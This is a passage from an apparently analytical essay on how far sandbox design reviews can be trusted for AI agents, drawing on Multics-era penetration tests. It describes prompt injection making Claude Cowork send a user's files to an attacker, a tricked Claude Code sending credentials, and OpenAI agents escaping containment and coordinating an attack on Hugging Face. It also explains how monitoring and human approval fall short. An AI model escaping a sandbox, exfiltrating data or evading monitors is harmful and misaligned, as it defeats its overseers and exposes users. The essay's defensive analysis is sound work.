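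One objection is that the record is selective, since successful attacks make better reports than failed ones. But Karger and Schell wrote in 1974 that managers of penetrated systems were very reluctant to release the details, so few reports of successful attacks became public. Both successes and failures are therefore missing from the record, and nobody knows in what proportion.

The AI record has the same problem. The public knows about Anthropic's incidents because the company searched its own files and published what it found. A developer that has never searched may have had similar incidents without knowing it, so it has none to report.

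The record is biased, so it cannot show how often well-designed systems have serious flaws, only that some do. It is therefore good evidence that a favourable design review does not rule out a serious flaw, though it gives little reason to think that any particular well-designed sandbox has one.

### What a good design contributes

Only 44% of the flaws that Landwehr and colleagues collected arose at the design stage, but good design also prevents mistakes that programmers would otherwise make later.

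One example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data and may overwrite something important. Karger and Schell found "essentially no buffer overflows" in the published history of Multics security problems, although by 2002 these were among the most common flaws in other systems. They credited the design, in which the programming language required programmers to state a maximum length for each piece of text and the hardware prevented data from being run as a program. Such mistakes were still possible, and one of the critical flaws of 1984 let a caller write past the end of a table.

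Design also affects how well the other checks work. Karger and Schell recommended a thorough search of Multics for flaws, which they thought worthwhile because the supervisor had a clear structure. They wrote that the same search of OS/360 or GCOS would be "a literally endless task". Hebbard and colleagues similarly found at Michigan that understanding how the system's protections depended on one another helped the students far more than trying to read all the code.

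These are good reasons to review a design first. But in both cases the benefit came from using the design to decide where to look for flaws, and someone still had to search for them.

Reviewers can also overlook a flaw that is entirely in the design, as happened with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that lets Claude work on files on a user's computer. Cowork ran Claude in a virtual machine that could contact only approved internet addresses, including that of Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The software that checked addresses worked as its designers intended, so a code audit would have found nothing wrong with it, and a proof that it followed its specification would have succeeded.

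A reviewer could have caught this on paper by asking what else people can do at each approved address. Anthropic instead learned it from someone who attacked the product, and now treats approval of an address as permission to use every function there.

### Stronger isolation and weaker connections

In 2002, Karger and Schell compared the size of Multics with that of SELinux, a set of access controls for Linux. The 1973 Multics supervisor, which MIT had thought too large to audit, was about 628,000 bytes. SELinux with its example rules was about 1,767,000 bytes, not counting the Linux kernel. They called these figures inexact, and bytes are a crude measure of complexity. But containers share the Linux kernel, so a container sandbox depends on far more code than Multics had.

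The best objection to the analogy is that good modern isolation doesn't expose all this code to the agent. Anthropic says that two of the six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine would survive even if Claude took complete control inside the machine, because they operate outside it. An attacker at that outer boundary faces a much narrower target than a GCOS user did.

Experience gives the objection some support. Anthropic reports that standard components held in every deployment it describes, including hypervisors and gVisor, a program that handles a container's requests so that most never reach the host's kernel. The failures were in software that Anthropic had written around these components. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used it as a base for their attack. Modal confirmed that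 the agents had not broken the isolation between its customers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agents already had what they needed and may not have tried to break the isolation.

So the 1970s record is a poor guide to a narrow, standard boundary that many people have attacked, but a better guide to what an operator adds to make the sandbox useful, such as a package service, a list of approved addresses or shared folders. These additions are often new, and few people outside the company have tested them. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was designed to ask users whether they trusted a project folder, but three of the flaws that outsiders reported let files in the folder start programs before the user had answered.

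A strong boundary weakens if its owner does not maintain it, as happened with the products that went more than a year without updates. OpenAI warns that several changes that seem unrelated to security can together open a gap within days or weeks. An approval therefore applies only to the system as it was on the day of the review, as was true of the Honeywell 645.

### Comparing an agent with a tiger team

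Karger and Schell's evaluation took 257 hours of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, gives public models a "time horizon" of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

It would be easy to conclude that a model can do about a tenth of what the Multics team did. But the 257 hours covered several separate attacks and the tools for repeating them. Karger and Schell's own figures give much shorter times for finding a flaw and confirming that it worked:

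| Multics flaw | Hours to find and confirm |
|---|---|
| Missing hardware check on the "execute" instruction | 65 |
| Argument validator | 6 |
| Signaller moved into the user's ring | 2.5 |
| Unlocked stack register | 8.5 |

By this measure, 27 hours is three to eleven times as long as each software flaw required. The same two sources can make a model look much weaker than the tiger team or easily strong enough, depending on which hours one counts.

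Neither comparison is sound, because the hours measure different things. The Multics figures are for people who already knew the system well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses times for skilled professionals who, like new employees, have little or no knowledge of the particular project. Such a person would have needed months to learn Multics before spending an hour finding the flaw in the validator, so the Multics tasks would be much longer than 2.5 to 65 hours on METR's scale. A model may have the advantage of having learned about common sandbox software during training.

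METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, whereas a tiger team doesn't know whether the part of the system it is reading contains a flaw, and has to judge where to look next. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. An attack on a sandbox needs some judgement, but models do best on work that a computer can check, and it is very easy to check whether the agent has reached the outside.

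Both sets of hours are also partly estimates. Karger and Schell kept no record of their hours as they worked. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set it used in January, and it estimated the times for the rest.

An agent can work for longer than its model's time horizon, and an operator can run many agents at once. If a model has an even chance of completing a task, ten independent attempts would all fail only about once in a thousand. Attempts by the same model aren't independent, but running thousands of agents still gives them many chances to succeed. Kinniment and colleagues found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would pass 257 hours in about a year, though this would not show that a model could repeat the Multics evaluation.

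The Hugging Face incident is more direct evidence, because OpenAI's agents worked together to do what a tiger team does. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) cites the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The incident shows that a large group of agents can match a tiger team against some sandboxes, but not that one agent working alone for an hour can.

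### Agents that are not trying to escape

A tiger team is trying to break in, whereas an AI agent is usually working on something else. Anthropic says that in the first three incidents it disclosed, Claude never deliberately tried to escape its test environment. If agents rarely look for a way out, a sandbox with a few flaws could contain them for years.

An operator who relies on tests such as Siren to judge an AI agent unlikely to attack is treating the sandbox as a benign environment, much as Karger and Schell accepted Multics only for users who all held a clearance. Like a clearance, these tests can make an attack seem unlikely, but they provide no evidence that the sandbox would stop one.

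A trustworthy agent can also help an attacker unintentionally. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's defences, tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending the colleague's login credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the instructions 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. It was doing what its user appeared to want, so nothing in its behaviour looked suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network addresses Claude could reach would have helped.

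OpenAI's agents got out without an outside attacker directing them, so an operator can't assume that an agent with an ordinary task won't try to get past the boundary.

### Defenders with the same tools

Developers can also use AI to find flaws, as Fan and colleagues did in container software, and they have some advantages. They can give their own agents the source code, the settings and a spare copy of the sandbox, and fix what the agents find before the sandbox goes into use.

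Whether this favours defenders depends largely on repairs. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed or not yet fixed. OpenAI's July repairs to its package service kept agents off the internet for only a few days. AI may shorten the time needed to find a flaw but not the time a company takes to install the repair.

A developer who sets agents to attack a sandbox is running a penetration test. If such searches for flaws become thorough and cheap to run, developers will have good reason to trust their sandboxes more, but because of the searches rather than the design review.

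### Detection and recovery

Hebbard and colleagues thought patching holes was futile in the long run. They suggested that money "may now be better spent on penetration detection and recovery rather than on prevention." On this view, a sandbox doesn't have to be perfect if its owner notices an escape quickly and can undo the damage.

The Michigan exercise did not test whether the computing centre would have noticed an intruder, because the centre had invited the students and was helping them. The Multics exercise provided some discouraging evidence about detection. Karger and Schell had feared that a crash would reveal their intentions, but they crashed the MIT system twice through typing errors and still finished their work. In 2002 they complained that most tests of intrusion detection systems replayed recorded attacks. They wanted these systems tested against a skilled attacker who was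 ready to erase the logs or take over the machine that kept them.

The evidence from the AI incidents is mixed. OpenAI's monitoring caught one takeover on the same day, but Jackson and Ford point out that the company had missed several earlier chances, and in June staff let the test go on after an alarm. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

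OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident, so one would expect the system to catch it.

An hour can also be too long, since the malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached real systems in about that time. A company can later restore a damaged file from a backup, but it can't take back a secret that someone has copied.

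Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Businesses asked why their security software could not monitor what Claude was doing inside Cowork. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the security software. Anthropic now lets administrators collect records afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

People make unreliable monitors too. Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each risky action, and they approved about 93% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone isn't proof of carelessness, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. An automatic check that can now replace user approval stops about 83% of the actions where Claude oversteps.

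Detection and recovery are therefore worth building, and they reduce how much depends on the boundary. They don't justify relying on design review alone, because a monitoring system is also a design that someone has to test.

### What sixty failed attacks would show

Suppose a developer has a model attack a sandbox 60 times, and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and each has the same unknown chance, *p*, of succeeding, the chance that all 60 fail is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the chance of escape is no more than 4.9% per attempt.

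That is weak assurance for anyone who plans to run many agents. A sandbox with a 0.1% chance of escape per run would survive all 60 attempts about 94% of the time, so the test would usually not distinguish it from a perfect one. Over 1,000 runs, however, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The developer would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to bring the limit down to 0.1% per attempt. It would need more than 58,000 to show that 1,000 runs have no more than a 5% chance of producing even one escape.

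These figures are also too optimistic because the assumptions behind them are usually false. Sixty attempts by one model with the same instructions may all try the same few ideas. If the model would never try the route that works, the failures after the first provide almost no additional evidence.

Attackers also learn from failure, so their chance of success changes over time. In May, OpenAI's agents failed to reach the internet through the package service, then succeeded, partly by using information they had shared with one another. After OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but agents got through about 35 hours later.

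Repeated attempts can make prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, much more likely to succeed. In Anthropic's figures for one standard test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. If the 100 attempts had been independent, each with a 0.1% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded about 9.5% of the time. Rounding may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that some of the test's scenarios resist almost every attack while others are easier to exploit, so repeated attempts on a resistant scenario achieve little. An estimate that assumes independent attempts can therefore be too high or too low, and an operator cannot correct it without knowing how attempts depend on one another.

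The formula also assumes that the sandbox and the attacker stay the same. Sixty failed attempts last month are weak evidence that the sandbox will hold if its package service has since changed, or if a new model is better at finding flaws. Upgrading the model makes the old test out of date even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

Failed attacks have some value, as Weissman argued, because they suggest how much skill an intruder would need. Hebbard and colleagues added that an exercise is likely to find the flaws that would be most obvious to a real intruder. An operator can use a run of failed attacks to decide what work to allow in the sandbox, but it doesn't prove that the sandbox has no flaws.

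### Building a case for one sandbox

Suppose a company wants to run 1,000 agent tasks in virtual machines that fetch software through one shared service. Each kind of evidence would address a different doubt about this setup, and would have to be gathered again after different events.

| Evidence | What it would add | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Exposes a shared service or password that gives separate agents a common way out, and identifies which parts the company must trust | When the design or the expected attacker changes |
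| Code audit | Finds mistakes in the parts the company wrote itself | When the code changes |
| Proof | Rules out certain mistakes in a small part, if its assumptions hold | When the code, the hardware or the required rule changes |
| Configuration check | Shows whether the sandbox as installed blocks the connections it should | Before every set of runs |
| Attack exercise | Finds flaws that work in practice, and gives a rough idea of the effort they take | After any significant change, and for each more capable model |
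| Test of the agent's behaviour | Estimates how often the agent would use a gap if it found one | For each new model or set of instructions |
| Monitoring drill | Shows whether staff notice a staged escape and stop it in time | When the monitoring, the staff or the procedures change |

The company should start with the design review, because it takes little effort at that stage and may remove the shared service before anyone builds it. If the service stays, the company should audit and attack it before doing more work on the virtual machines, which many others have already tested. The configuration check probably offers the most benefit for the effort, since it may take only minutes and would have revealed the open connection behind Anthropic's four incidents.

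The company can't simply add these results together. If the reviewers, auditors and attacking agents all assume that the package service is safe, their agreement adds little evidence. The company would learn more from an outside team that had not read the earlier reports and was free to attack any part of the system.

It can also reduce how much depends on the evidence. For example, Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, so an agent that takes over the machine will not find them there.
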